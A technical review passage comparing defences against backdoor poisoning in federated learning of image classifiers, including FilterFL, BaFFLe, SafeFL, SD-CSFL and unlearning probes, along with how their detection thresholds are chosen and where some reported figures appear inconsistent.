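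Fixed synthetic inputs also become outdated as the model trains. Dou and colleagues build SafeFL's synthetic data from the first 25 global models on CIFAR-10 and use the same data until round 1,500. Data that reproduce early training may be a poor test of a model that has since learned much finer distinctions. If the model's loss on these data gets close to zero, it can't fall much further. This matters less for SafeFL, which compares client models only within a round, than for a server that tracks the aggregated model over time.

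The new images reveal the attack only in the round when it happens. In round 104 the backdoor is already part of the global model, so the generator avoids the trigger and the drop returns to its usual level. A normal value after an alarm therefore does not mean that the backdoor is gone. Plotting the drops as the progress of one input also makes little sense, since each comes from a different image, a different pair of models and a generator that started from random parameters.

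An image from one round cannot serve as a contrast image in the next. The image from round 103 has a loss of 0.05 under that round's aggregated model, which becomes the global model of round 104, so its loss can drop by at most 0.05 in the next round. The server can still keep the image as a fixed input for later rounds. Its loss of 0.08 in round 104 suggests that the backdoor is still there. The server can therefore use new images to detect when a backdoor arrives and saved ones to check whether it persists.

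*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) describes DifFense, a defence in which the server generates new test inputs every round from the same few validation images. The starting points stay constant, but the inputs can adapt to the current models. However, the server needs some real images, and DifFense uses the inputs to look for outliers among the client models.

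### Few methods test the aggregated model this way

FilterFL appears to be the only published defence that uses the aggregated model's output on generated inputs, although a less prominent one may exist. It uses that output only to create the images, and bases its decision on the client models. No published method seems to accept or reject the aggregated model itself based on its loss on generated inputs.

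SafeFL and DifFense generate inputs but score client models rather than the aggregated model. FedMAST, the system in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, calculates 22 structural features of the client updates and six more that describe how their spectrum drifts, and it uses no test inputs. The evidence for a loss test on the aggregated model is therefore indirect. The experiment on handwritten digits shows that the signal can exist, and FilterFL's results show that the images are useful for choosing among client models. Neither measures how often a server would be right if it had only the aggregated model and its loss drop.

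### BaFFLe: changes in error rates on clients' data

The closest tested alternative is BaFFLe, the defence by Andreina and colleagues in which clients vote on the aggregated model. It also compares successive versions of the shared model, but it uses the clients' real data and counts errors instead of measuring loss. In the main experiments, it works as follows:

1. The server sends the aggregated model to ten randomly chosen clients, together with the 21 global models it accepted most recently.
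2. Each client runs all these models on its own data. For every class, it records the share of its images that belong to the class and that the model gets wrong, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to the class.
3. The client calculates how these error rates changed between each model and the next. With ten classes, every change consists of 20 numbers.
4. It checks whether the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, and votes to accept or reject the aggregated model.
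5. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server discards the aggregated model and starts the next round from the previous global model.

Suppose that a client has 500 images, including 50 cars, and that the previous global model misclassified five of the cars. An attacker then trains the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. The client has no such images, but the backdoor also makes the model slightly more likely to classify other cars as birds, and it now misclassifies 12 of the client's 50 cars. The error for "car" has risen from 1.0% to 2.4% of the client's images, and the share wrongly classified as birds has risen too. Overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.4 percentage points, but the change is concentrated in two classes.

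The client uses the local outlier factor to decide whether a change is unusual. This factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A value near 1 means that the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and a higher value means that it is more isolated. The client votes against an aggregated model if its factor is above the average for the last five accepted updates. If those updates had factors of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0, the threshold would be 1.04, and the client would vote against a model with a factor of 1.05 as well as one with 1.60.

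A single vote is not very reliable. When the server alone ran the test on its own share of CIFAR-10, with a history of 10 or 20 changes, it rejected between 11% and 19% of honest models. When ten clients voted and rejection required five votes, the rate fell to between 0.7% and 2.9%.

The quorum, the number of votes needed to reject a model, also limits what malicious voters can do. If three of the ten voters are malicious, a quorum of at least four prevents them from rejecting an honest model by themselves, and a quorum of at most seven allows the honest voters to reject a poisoned model by themselves. But some honest clients may lack the images that would show the change. Andreina and colleagues calculate that if half of the honest clients misjudge a poisoned model, the vote can tolerate three malicious clients out of ten. They recommend a quorum of five to seven.

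BaFFLe was tested against model replacement by a single client. With a history of 20 changes and a quorum of five, clients and server together detected every poisoned model on CIFAR-10 and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Detection depended heavily on the length of the history. With only ten changes, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the clients-only version missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, depending on how the data were divided.

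BaFFLe also did well against an attacker who knew the method and submitted a model only if it passed the test on the attacker's own data. Clients and server together again caught every such model on CIFAR-10, but the server alone missed a third of them in two of the three data splits. The attacker could not check how the model would behave on other clients' images.

These attacks used natural features or relabelled a whole class, and Andreina and colleagues designed the test mainly for natural features. A small pixel pattern that never occurs in the clients' images might change their error rates much less. Synthetic inputs could have an advantage because a generator can search for the pattern itself, rather than relying on the backdoor's side effects on real images. However, BaFFLe uses a stable set of real inputs for each client, so its error rates remain comparable from round to round.

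### FL-LTD: losses reported by clients

A server could also avoid generating inputs by asking clients for their losses. Bhaskar, B and P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, propose a method of this kind called FL-LTD. After local training, each client sends its average training loss along with its update. The loss describes the client's training on private data and not the aggregated model. The server calculates the relative change since the last round,

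$$\Delta_i^{t}=\frac{\lvert \ell_i^{t}-\ell_i^{t-1}\rvert}{\ell_i^{t-1}+\epsilon},$$

where $\ell_i^{t}$ is the loss that client $i$ reports in round $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.45 is a change of about 10%, and a rise from 0.50 to 1.50 is a change of about 200%. FL-LTD flags a client if the change exceeds a high threshold. A change below a low threshold may mean that the client is not really training, so FL-LTD flags that too, unless the loss is already so low that it has little room to fall. The server still includes flagged clients but reduces their weight in the average, and keeps it low for a fixed number of rounds after the last suspicious report, so that one normal report doesn't restore a client's full influence.

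Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. The final accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.41 for plain averaging. The malicious client altered the loss it reported, and they did not test a backdoor. The result is hard to interpret because plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a false report alone could not have reduced its accuracy to 0.41. The client must also have sent a harmful model, or something else must have differed between the two runs.

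The 2022 defence for medical image generation also relies on clients to report their generator's loss. The server looks for outliers among these losses and counts how often it flags each client. A high loss is the warning sign in this defence because the trigger disrupts the generator's training, whereas in FilterFL the warning sign is a low loss on the generated image.

Both methods can work if the malicious client reports its loss truthfully or lies clumsily. A careful attacker can report a plausible loss, such as 0.48 after a previous report of 0.50, whatever happened during training. It could also train a second, clean model and report that model's loss. The server can't recompute the loss because it has no access to the client's data.

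BaFFLe also depends on client reports, but ten clients evaluate the same aggregated model, so honest clients can outvote one that lies. In FL-LTD, each client reports on its own training, and no other client can contradict its report.

A loss that the server computes is harder to falsify because the server holds both the model and the inputs. A client can influence the result only through the parameters it submits. In FilterFL, the client must submit them before the server generates that round's images, so it cannot prepare for those particular images. It could train its model to respond less confidently in general, but if it weakens the response to the trigger too much, the backdoor will stop working.

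## How detection thresholds are chosen

The server needs a threshold to decide whether a model's loss is suspicious. Choosing one is difficult because the server has no confirmed examples of poisoned models and usually cannot be sure which models are honest. The threshold can be a constant, or it can depend on the other clients in the round, on recent rounds or on a set of reference scores. None of the defences below takes its threshold from a separate set of reference scores, although one borrows the idea. BaFFLe compares the aggregated model with recently accepted ones, while the other defences score client models or averages over small groups of clients. Some of the rules for client models could also work for the aggregated model, but others need many models to compare.

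### A fixed confidence level

FilterFL excludes any client model that assigns at least one of the round's generated images to the intended class with a probability above a constant, ρ. Yang and colleagues set ρ to 0.5, so a client model is excluded if its loss on any image is below 0.69. The rule works only if clean client models don't classify the images with high confidence and the same threshold separates them from poisoned models in every round.

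They tested six values on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for IID data and for the most uneven data.

| ρ | Accuracy, IID | Attack success, IID | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | Attack success, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85.58% | 2.25% | 45.63% | 8.31% |
| 0.30 | 86.26% | 2.40% | 62.45% | 7.66% |
| 0.40 | 86.54% | 2.26% | 72.59% | 7.44% |
| 0.50 | 86.66% | 2.33% | 72.63% | 7.42% |
| 0.60 | 86.53% | 2.31% | 75.45% | 45.52% |
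| 0.70 | 85.45% | 7.46% | 76.69% | 91.23% |

Any threshold from 0.20 to 0.60 works with IID data, but only 0.40 and 0.50 work with α = 0.1. In that setting, lower thresholds exclude so many honest clients that accuracy falls far below the 74.17% reached with no attack and no defence, and higher thresholds let the backdoor in. Since 0.40 gives almost the same results as 0.50 and is further from the point where the defence fails, it might have been the safer choice.

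The operator of a real server could not repeat this test, because they do not know how uneven their clients' data are and cannot measure attack success. They would have to rely on a value chosen on CIFAR-10, which may not suit their own task. The number of classes may also matter. A uniform prediction gives each class a probability of 0.10 with ten classes but 0.01 with a hundred, so a probability of 0.20 is a much stronger response with a hundred classes.

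A fixed threshold lets the server judge each client model separately. The server excludes nobody if no client responds strongly to the images, and it can exclude most clients if most of them do. On MNIST, when eight of the ten clients in each round were malicious, FilterFL kept the attack success rate at 0.75%, although main-task accuracy fell from 98.38% to 94.55%.

The server could apply the same kind of threshold to the aggregated model, but probably at a different value. In the averaging example above, one poisoned client model among ten raised the aggregated model's probability of "bird" only to 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 would miss that response, while one low enough to catch it, such as 0.15, might also flag many changes learned from honest clients.

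### Comparison with other clients in the same round

SafeFL compares the client models' losses within a round instead of using a constant threshold. Dou and colleagues tested two rules for deciding when a loss is suspiciously high.

The median rule accepts a client model if its loss is no higher than the round's median. Suppose seven honest clients have losses of 0.41, 0.42, 0.43, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.47, and three malicious clients have losses of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The median is 0.455, so the server flags all three malicious clients and the two honest clients with losses of 0.46 and 0.47.

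The clustering rule groups the losses using mean-shift clustering and accepts the largest group. Mean-shift starts from each loss and repeatedly moves to the average of the nearby losses until it settles where they are densest. Losses that lead to the same place form a group. In the example, the seven honest losses would form the largest group, so the server would flag only the three malicious clients. If all ten losses lay between 0.41 and 0.50, they would probably form a single group and the server would flag no clients, while the median rule would still flag five.

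Dou and colleagues tested both rules on five datasets, with 30% of the clients malicious and every client taking part in every round. The table gives the range across the datasets. The "Trim" attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy and plants no backdoor. "Scaling" plants a backdoor with an enlarged update, and "DBA" divides the trigger among several clients. In the last two rows, the malicious clients are split between two attacks.

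| Attack | Detection accuracy, median rule | Detection accuracy, clustering rule | Honest clients flagged, clustering rule | Malicious clients missed, clustering rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92–99% | 98–100% | 0–2% | n/a |
| Trim | 89–94% | 96–100% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| Scaling | 91–100% | 94–100% | 0–6% | 0–10% |
| DBA | 94–100% | 98–100% | 0–2% | 0–3% |
| Trim and DBA | 91–100% | 96–100% | 0–6% | 0% |
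| Scaling and DBA | 87–99% | 96–100% | 0–4% | 0–3% |

Detection accuracy is the share of clients that the rule classifies correctly. A rule that flagged no clients would score 70% under attack, because 70% of the clients are honest.

The last two columns swap the published labels, which appear to be reversed. As published, one row gives a competing defence a false-positive rate of 100%, a false-negative rate of 0% and a detection accuracy of 70%. Those two rates would mean it flagged every client, but then its accuracy would be 30%. An accuracy of 70% is consistent with flagging no clients. SafeFL's figures also fit better with the labels swapped.

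A more serious problem is that the median rule, as described, cannot produce the accuracies reported for it. The rule flags half of the clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. With 100 honest clients, it flags 50 of them, so its detection accuracy should be 50%. If 30 of the 100 are malicious, the best it can do is catch all 30 and flag 20 of the 70 honest ones, which gives an accuracy of 80% and a false-positive rate of 29%. Yet the paper reports accuracies of 92% to 99% without an attack and 87% to 100% with one. Averaging over rounds does not explain the difference, because the same limit applies in each round after the warm-up period, which takes up only 25 of the 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10.

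The clustering rule has no such limit, and its results are at least possible. It also produced a better final model in some tests. Under DBA on CIFAR-10, for example, the attack success rate was 5% with clustering and 20% with the median rule.

Clustering assumes that honest clients' losses form a single cluster, and that it is the largest. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the clients' data was only moderately uneven. The researchers divided the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and each image had a 50% chance of going to the group for its class. The rest were spread over the other groups, so every client could expect to see every class. As with the clustering of early client models, much more uneven data could split the honest clients into several clusters, and the server would flag those outside the largest one.

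Neither rule can score the aggregated model, because each round produces only one. A server that has only that model must compare its score with a constant or with the scores of models from other rounds.

### Comparison with recent rounds

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a threshold that adapts as training proceeds. It uses a modified form of secure aggregation that randomly divides clients into subgroups and reveals only the leading bits of each subgroup's combined model, so the server cannot inspect any single client's update. Clients do not know who else is in their subgroup, which makes it hard for attackers to coordinate their updates.

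This method scores parameters and uses neither losses nor synthetic inputs. The server measures how far each subgroup's model lies from the global model and calculates the standard deviation of these distances, $s_t$. If attackers have enlarged their updates, subgroups that contain more of them will lie further away, and the standard deviation will rise. The threshold for round $t$ is

$$\xi_t=\frac{\kappa}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}s_{t-j},$$

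which is the average standard deviation over the last $T$ rounds multiplied by an expansion factor $\kappa$. If the recent average is 0.50 and $\kappa$ is 1.2, the threshold is 0.60. The factor allows for ordinary variation, and the moving average follows the gradual decline in the distances as the model converges.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients in 27 subgroups on CIFAR-10. When the attack came near the end of training, the server detected it in every attacked round and flagged no honest subgroups in most settings. When five attackers were active from the start, the server's threshold missed them in the first few rounds, when honest subgroups also differed widely. The backdoor from those rounds later faded. A tighter threshold occasionally produced false alarms.

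A server could use the same formula for the aggregated model by replacing the standard deviation with the loss drop. In the invented example above, the drops in rounds 101 and 102 were 1.20 and 1.05. With $T=2$ and $\kappa=1.2$, the threshold for round 103 would be 1.35, and the drop of 2.25 would raise an alarm. The server should then leave 2.25 out of the average. Otherwise, the threshold for round 104 would be 1.98, and a second backdoor with a drop of 1.80 would go undetected.

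The rule assumes that recent rounds were honest. An attacker who stays just below the threshold can raise it gradually. With $T=5$ and $\kappa=1.2$, the threshold could grow by about 6% per round and double in roughly 11 rounds. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would not work because a backdoor needs a minimum level of scaling, so the attacker's first effective update would cause a visible jump. The *BackFed* results cast doubt on this argument because a slow attack succeeded about half the time even with a cap on the size of every update.

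### A percentile of honest scores

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that chooses a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. It needs a set of calibration scores from cases known to be normal. Suppose that the server has the loss drops from 99 honest rounds and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. It proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the 99 drops from smallest to largest.
2. Add one for the new round, which makes 100 scores, and take 95% of that number.
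3. Use the 95th smallest drop as the threshold, and raise an alarm if the new round's drop exceeds it.

If the new round is also honest, its drop is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds whatever distribution the drops follow, but a 5% rate needs at least 19 calibration scores and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

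The calculation also requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Loss drops from successive training rounds are not exchangeable because they tend to shrink as the model converges. If the 99 calibration rounds come from early training, the threshold might be 1.60, while later honest rounds produce drops of around 0.90. The server would then raise almost no false alarms, but it would also miss a backdoor with a drop of 1.40.

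The drops could also change abruptly. In SafeFL's CIFAR-10 experiments, the server halved the learning rate every 250 rounds after round 1,000, which presumably made the model change less in each round. A server can limit the mismatch by using only recent scores, but then it has fewer of them, and the 5% is only approximate.

### SD-CSFL: a percentile of the current round

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues applied a percentile threshold to client models. Before training, the server uses Stable Diffusion to generate images from prompts that ask for bold brushstrokes and other artistic effects. They generated 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a collection of photographs of 525 bird species. The server samples each class about equally often, which gave lower attack success than unbalanced sampling.

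Each client model's score is its average entropy on these images. For one image, the entropy is

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{C}p_k(x)\log p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy measures how unsure the model is, whereas cross-entropy loss also depends on whether it favours the right class. Suppose that a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. Its entropy is 0.08 whether the picture shows a bird or a truck. Its loss is 0.01 if the correct class is "bird" but 6.80 if it is "truck". Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident mistake.

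Alharbi and colleagues expect backdoored models to have higher entropy on clean images, because the attacker trains them towards two conflicting goals, which makes their predictions less certain. The images do not contain the trigger, so the method depends on this side effect of the attack.

SD-CSFL sets its thresholds using scores from the client models it is testing, whereas a standard conformal test would compare them with scores from models known to be honest. The server flags clients whose scores fall in the lowest or highest δ/2 of the round, where δ is a chosen false-positive budget. All the main experiments used δ = 0.60, so the server kept only the middle 40% of clients.

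With 30 clients, this rule flags about 18 in every round, even if all of them are honest. If 12 are malicious and it catches them all, it must also flag about six of the 18 honest clients, or 33%. Alharbi and colleagues report that it caught all the malicious clients while flagging only 17% of the honest ones at α = 0.9 and 20% at α = 0.5. These figures do not fit the rule as described. At δ = 0.25, the rule can flag about eight clients, so it can catch at most 67% of the 12 malicious ones, but the reported rate at α = 0.9 is also too high, at 75%.

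Because the range is symmetrical, it can also miss malicious clients. If the 12 malicious clients had the 12 highest entropies, the upper threshold would flag only nine, and the other three would enter the average. Catching all 12 requires at least three to have unusually low entropy.

Alharbi and colleagues state that the false-positive rate in each round will not exceed δ if the honest clients are approximately exchangeable. At δ = 0.60, this would allow the server to reject 60% of the honest clients. The limit holds when every client is honest, but under attack it also requires the malicious scores to be extreme enough, because those scores help determine the thresholds. If the 12 malicious clients all had scores in the middle of the range, the rule would keep them and reject all 18 honest clients.

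They also compared the percentile rule with one that flags any score more than a certain number of standard deviations from the median. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the clients malicious:

| Rule | Honest flagged, α = 0.9 | Malicious caught, α = 0.9 | Honest flagged, α = 0.5 | Malicious caught, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ± 1.5 standard deviations | 2% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
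| Median ± 0.5 standard deviations | 6% | 93% | 18% | 67% |
| Middle 40% of scores | 17% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The standard-deviation rule does not have to flag a fixed share of clients, which is an advantage when every client in a round is honest. At α = 0.9, the narrower version caught nearly all malicious clients while flagging far fewer honest ones. It did much worse when the clients' data differed more. A few extreme scores can inflate the standard deviation and widen the accepted range, whereas percentiles depend only on the order of the scores.

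Alharbi and colleagues report an 80% reduction in backdoor success compared with other defences. Since the reported detection rates conflict with the rule, it is hard to know how much of this reduction came from the threshold. A percentile within the round also does not work for a single aggregated model. The 99-score procedure could score that model, but SD-CSFL did not test this use.

### False alarms over a whole training run

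A false-alarm rate that looks low for one round can be high for a complete training run. If each honest round has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 rounds is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

The expected number is two. FilterFL's CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 2,000 rounds, in which a 1% rate would produce about 20 false alarms.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in 200 rounds at 5%, the server would need a false alarm rate of about 0.026% per round, or one in 3,900. A conformal threshold that strict would need about 3,900 calibration scores from clean models, far more than the run itself could supply. The server could use scores from earlier training runs on similar data, if it had any, but those models might behave differently.

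False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A client with unusual data may cause one whenever the server selects it, and a threshold that is slightly too low will remain too low in later rounds. Reusing the same 99 calibration scores also links false alarms across rounds, because the 5% rate is an average over possible sets of scores. For any one set, the actual rate would typically differ from 5% by about two percentage points, even if training did not change the scores.

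### One test for every class

The server does not know the target class, so it has to test every class. If each class independently has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm in a round, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% with ten classes, 35% with the 43 classes of GTSRB and 63% with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For a 1% rate per round, each of ten classes would get 0.1%, and each of 100 classes would get 0.01%. This keeps the false-alarm rate per round at or below 1% even if the tests are not independent. But a stricter threshold for each class makes a weak response to a trigger easier to miss. It also requires many more calibration scores: at 0.01% per class, the server would need 9,999 for every class.

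A simpler solution is to use only the largest loss drop in each round. If a round's drops for ten classes range from 0.30 to 1.20, its score is 1.20, and the server compares it with the largest drops from earlier rounds. Because each calibration score is already the largest drop across all classes, 99 scores are enough for a 1% false-alarm rate per round. However, the test can become less sensitive for some classes. If the drop for "truck" is often large in honest rounds, it will raise the threshold for "bird" as well. The server could first divide each class's drop by the usual drop for that class, but it would have to estimate the usual drop from honest rounds.

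FilterFL uses the same ρ for every class and does not correct for the number of comparisons. With ten clients and ten classes, it makes 100 comparisons per round, and with 100 classes it makes 1,000. Yang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these comparisons on accuracy and attack success, but they did not report how often the rule excluded an honest client.

### The warm-up period

A threshold based on past scores needs a warm-up period to collect them. SAFELearning needs the previous $T$ rounds, and BaFFLe needs its history of accepted models. SafeFL also has a warm-up period of 25 or 30 rounds, which it uses to build its synthetic data. FilterFL can start immediately because its threshold is a constant.

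Scores from the first rounds are the easiest to collect but the least suitable for calibrating a loss test on the aggregated model, because the loss drops are large then and a threshold based on them will be too high later. Collecting scores only after the drops have settled would be better, but it leaves the model without a calibrated test for longer. FilterFL's MNIST experiments lasted only 100 rounds, so collecting 99 scores for a 1% threshold would have taken almost the entire run.

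The server also has to assume that nobody attacks during the warm-up. An attack in that period can both plant a backdoor before the test begins and raise the later threshold. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted very early soon disappear, which is some reassurance, but less so when the warm-up continues until the model has nearly converged.

### Missed backdoors and rejected honest work

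If the scores of honest and poisoned models overlap, no threshold can avoid both false alarms and missed backdoors. Which error is worse depends on what happens after an alarm. Rejecting an aggregated model loses a whole round of training, whereas flagging a client model loses only that client's contribution. Two wrongly rejected rounds out of 200 would waste 1% of the training, which may be acceptable because a backdoor that gets through can last for hundreds of rounds. Two false alarms would be harder to accept if engineers had to stop training and investigate each one.

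Most alarms may be false even when the test is good. Suppose an attacker poisons one round in 200, and the test detects 90% of poisoned rounds with a 1% false-alarm rate. On average, 200 rounds will produce 0.9 true alarms and about 2 false ones, so only about 31% of alarms will be real. Any automatic response therefore has to do little harm when the alarm is false.

A strict threshold is also more likely to reject honest clients with unusual data than other honest clients, such as the one with many pictures of a rare traffic sign. If that client is rejected every time it takes part, the model may never learn the sign. This may partly explain why FilterFL's accuracy fell to 45.63% at ρ = 0.20 with very uneven data but stayed at 85.58% with IID data. The average false-alarm rate does not show whether the same clients are rejected repeatedly, so the server should also count rejections for each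 client where it can identify them.

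## Excluding the responsible updates in the same round

The server calculates the aggregated model before sending it to any client, so it can still prevent a backdoor from spreading. At least one of the client models in the average must have introduced the backdoor. If the server can tell which ones did, it can average only the others and send out the result. The next round then starts from a clean global model, which FilterFL needs for its comparison.

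### FilterFL's third stage

In FilterFL's third stage, the server runs the round's possible trigger images, one per class, through every client model. It excludes any model whose confidence in an image's intended class exceeds 0.5, and averages the rest to make the next global model.

Suppose that client 4 has planted a backdoor for "bird", and client 7 is honest but has unusually many truck photographs. Client 4's model gives the bird image a probability of 0.96 for "bird", and client 7's model gives the truck image a probability of 0.58 for "truck". All the other probabilities are below 0.30. The server excludes both models and averages the other eight. This removes the backdoor, but it also discards what client 7's update would have added to the global model's knowledge of trucks in that round.

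FilterFL runs all three stages in every round, whether or not the aggregated model looks backdoored. A server could instead run the third stage only when a loss test flags the aggregated model. That would protect honest clients in rounds when the test flags nothing, but if the test missed a backdoor, the server would accept a poisoned client model that the third stage might have caught.

It would also save little time, since the generators take up most of the computing time. With ten clients and ten classes, the third stage involves only 100 classifications. Yang and colleagues found that the complete defence added 3.9 seconds on CIFAR-100, while one client's local training took 1.3 seconds on average.

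The server can also check the outcome by running the same images through the new average. If the loss on the bird image is still low, the average probably still includes at least one poisoned model.

### Results with FilterFL

The main experiments again had 100 clients, with ten in each round and 10% malicious by default. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, FilterFL reduced the attack success rate from 92.80% to 2.48%, with a main-task accuracy of 85.46%. Neither measure showed any remaining effect of the backdoor, since an unattacked model had an attack success rate of 2.51% and an accuracy of 85.52%. The unattacked model's attack success rate is above zero because it also mistakes some triggered images for birds.

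The results were similar when the clients' data differed much more, at α = 0.1:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FilterFL | Attack success, no attack | Accuracy, FilterFL | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.75% | 0.70% | 0.32% | 97.23% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.04% | 7.42% | 6.50% | 72.63% | 74.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.41% | 0.60% | 0.58% | 50.70% | 50.97% |
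| GTSRB | 98.79% | 0.48% | 0.06% | 96.04% | 96.36% |

Most of the 7.42% on CIFAR-10 reflects a weaker classifier that makes more mistakes of every kind. The small losses in accuracy are hard to interpret, because a gap of one or two points may not come from the defence. With an attack and no defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.12%, almost three points higher than with no attack, perhaps by chance or because the malicious clients used a lower learning rate.

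Seven other defences did much worse on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. Krum, which keeps only the client model closest to the others, held the attack success rate to 3.74%, but its accuracy was 39.08%. The other six left the attack success rate at 89% or higher.

Yang and colleagues also tried different attacks on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. These included a single attack in the last tenth of training, a trigger divided among clients, and Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Attack success rates ranged from 68% to 98% without a defence, and FilterFL kept all of them below 2.5%.

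On MNIST with 80% of all clients malicious, the attack success rate was 0.85% and main-task accuracy was 93.82%, close to the results with exactly eight malicious clients in every round. The accuracy was 4.56 points lower than with no attack, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of honest contributions. Rounds had two honest clients on average, and about one round in ten would have had none. If the server excluded every malicious update in such a round, it would have no updates to average and would have to keep the previous global model.

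They varied the share of malicious clients only on MNIST, the easiest of the four datasets. All these figures come from the 2023 version of the method.

### Unlearning probes

A server can also look for the responsible clients without reconstructing a trigger. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, do this with machine unlearning, which normally removes something a model has learned, for example by training it in reverse so that its loss on certain data rises. In their method, MASA, the server trains a copy of each client model in reverse on a small set of clean, labelled images and adds up the losses along the way. It treats an unusually high total as a sign of a backdoor.

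Xu and colleagues reason that the parameters behind a backdoor are barely active on clean images. Reverse training would therefore act mainly on the other parameters, making the model forget its ordinary task faster than an honest one does. In a small trial with six clients, the two malicious models had clearly higher losses on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the explanation is less certain than this result.

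Honest models trained on different classes also forget at different speeds. To reduce these differences, the server first mixes each client's update with the average:

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_t + \lambda\,\Delta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\Delta}.$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model, $\Delta_i$ is the client's change to it, and $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change across all clients. The model under test is a client model with some of the aggregated model mixed in. With $\lambda = 0.7$, 30% of the change comes from the average. Mixing also adds a little of the attackers' changes to the honest models, but it helped overall. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the server accepted 6.8% of malicious models with mixing and 12.5% without it.

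MASA then calculates how many standard deviations each total lies above the round's median and excludes any client with a score of 1 or more. Suppose eight honest clients have totals of 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23, and two malicious clients have 58 and 60. The median is 21 and the standard deviation is 15.5, so the malicious clients score 2.4 and 2.5, while the highest honest score is 0.1.

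The malicious scores are modest because the attackers' own totals inflate the standard deviation. If a fifth of the clients share one high total and the rest share one low total, the attackers score 2.5 however large the gap. This helps explain why raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 in the CIFAR-10 experiments increased the share of malicious models that got through from 6.8% to 95.3%.

In a round with no attack, nothing inflates the standard deviation. If the honest totals follow a bell curve, about 16% lie more than one standard deviation above the median, so MASA would exclude roughly three of 20 honest clients. This seems to do little harm when the clients have similar (IID) data, since accuracy without an attack was only about 0.2 points lower on both datasets than with plain averaging.

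Xu and colleagues used 1% of the original training data, or 500 images, as the clean images, but report very similar results with images from a generative model. Synthetic inputs can therefore work here too, if they resemble the inputs in the clients' task.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURA, a method that reduces the requirement to ten real images. A few steps of reverse training on so few images barely separate honest from malicious models, so SURA takes 12 steps on the same ten images. Networks with batch normalisation keep running averages of the signals passing through their layers, and the extra steps change those averages differently in each client model, which distorts the final loss. SURA therefore restores the global model's averages before measuring how far the loss has risen.

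Kim and colleagues compared versions with and without restored averages, setting both to reject honest clients at the same rate. At 12 steps, restoring the averages lowered the attack success rate from 29.00% to 0.83%.

SURA also replaces the standard deviation with a measure based on the median distance from the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. In the example above, the two malicious clients would score about 17 instead of 2.5. Unlike the other defences, SURA has a reference set, made up of scores from separate, honest training runs. Kim and colleagues set the cutoff at 2.03 so that about 2% of these scores would exceed it.

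They tested SURA on CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1. All 20 clients took part in each of the 100 rounds, and four were malicious. These are the average attack success rates across six attacks:

| Defence | Clean images | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 99.32% | 53.27% |
| MASA | 10 | 80.14% | 52.47% |
| MASA | 500 | 0.35% | 52.52% |
| SURA | 10 | 0.53% | 52.43% |
| Perfect removal of malicious clients | 0 | 0.29% | 52.71% |

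SURA caught 95.2% of the malicious client models and rejected 1.65% of the honest ones. The choice of images mattered little, even though ten images can cover at most ten of the 100 classes. Across four different sets, the average attack success rate stayed between 0.44% and 0.97%.

The method worked less well on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Kim and colleagues kept all the settings from CIFAR-100, and the average attack success rate rose to 26.13%. MASA did worse still, at 48.65% with 500 images. SURA also depends on keeping its ten images secret. An attacker who knew them and adjusted the direction and size of its update reached 94.91%, compared with 0.37% for one who did not.

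Unlike FilterFL, both probes compare clients with the round's median and so need an honest majority. SURA accepts every client at or below the median, so if eight of ten clients were malicious, it would keep at least five, at least three of them malicious. But neither probe needs a clean previous global model for a contrast image, so missing one attack does not necessarily stop them from detecting later ones.

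### Dropping clients, rejecting the round or changing the average

A server that drops a client after a false alarm loses only that client's contribution, but the losses add up if it repeatedly rejects the same clients, which does happen. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports that FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. Five clients accounted for a third of these rejections but only 6.5% of honest appearances, and the server rejected them 69% of the time.

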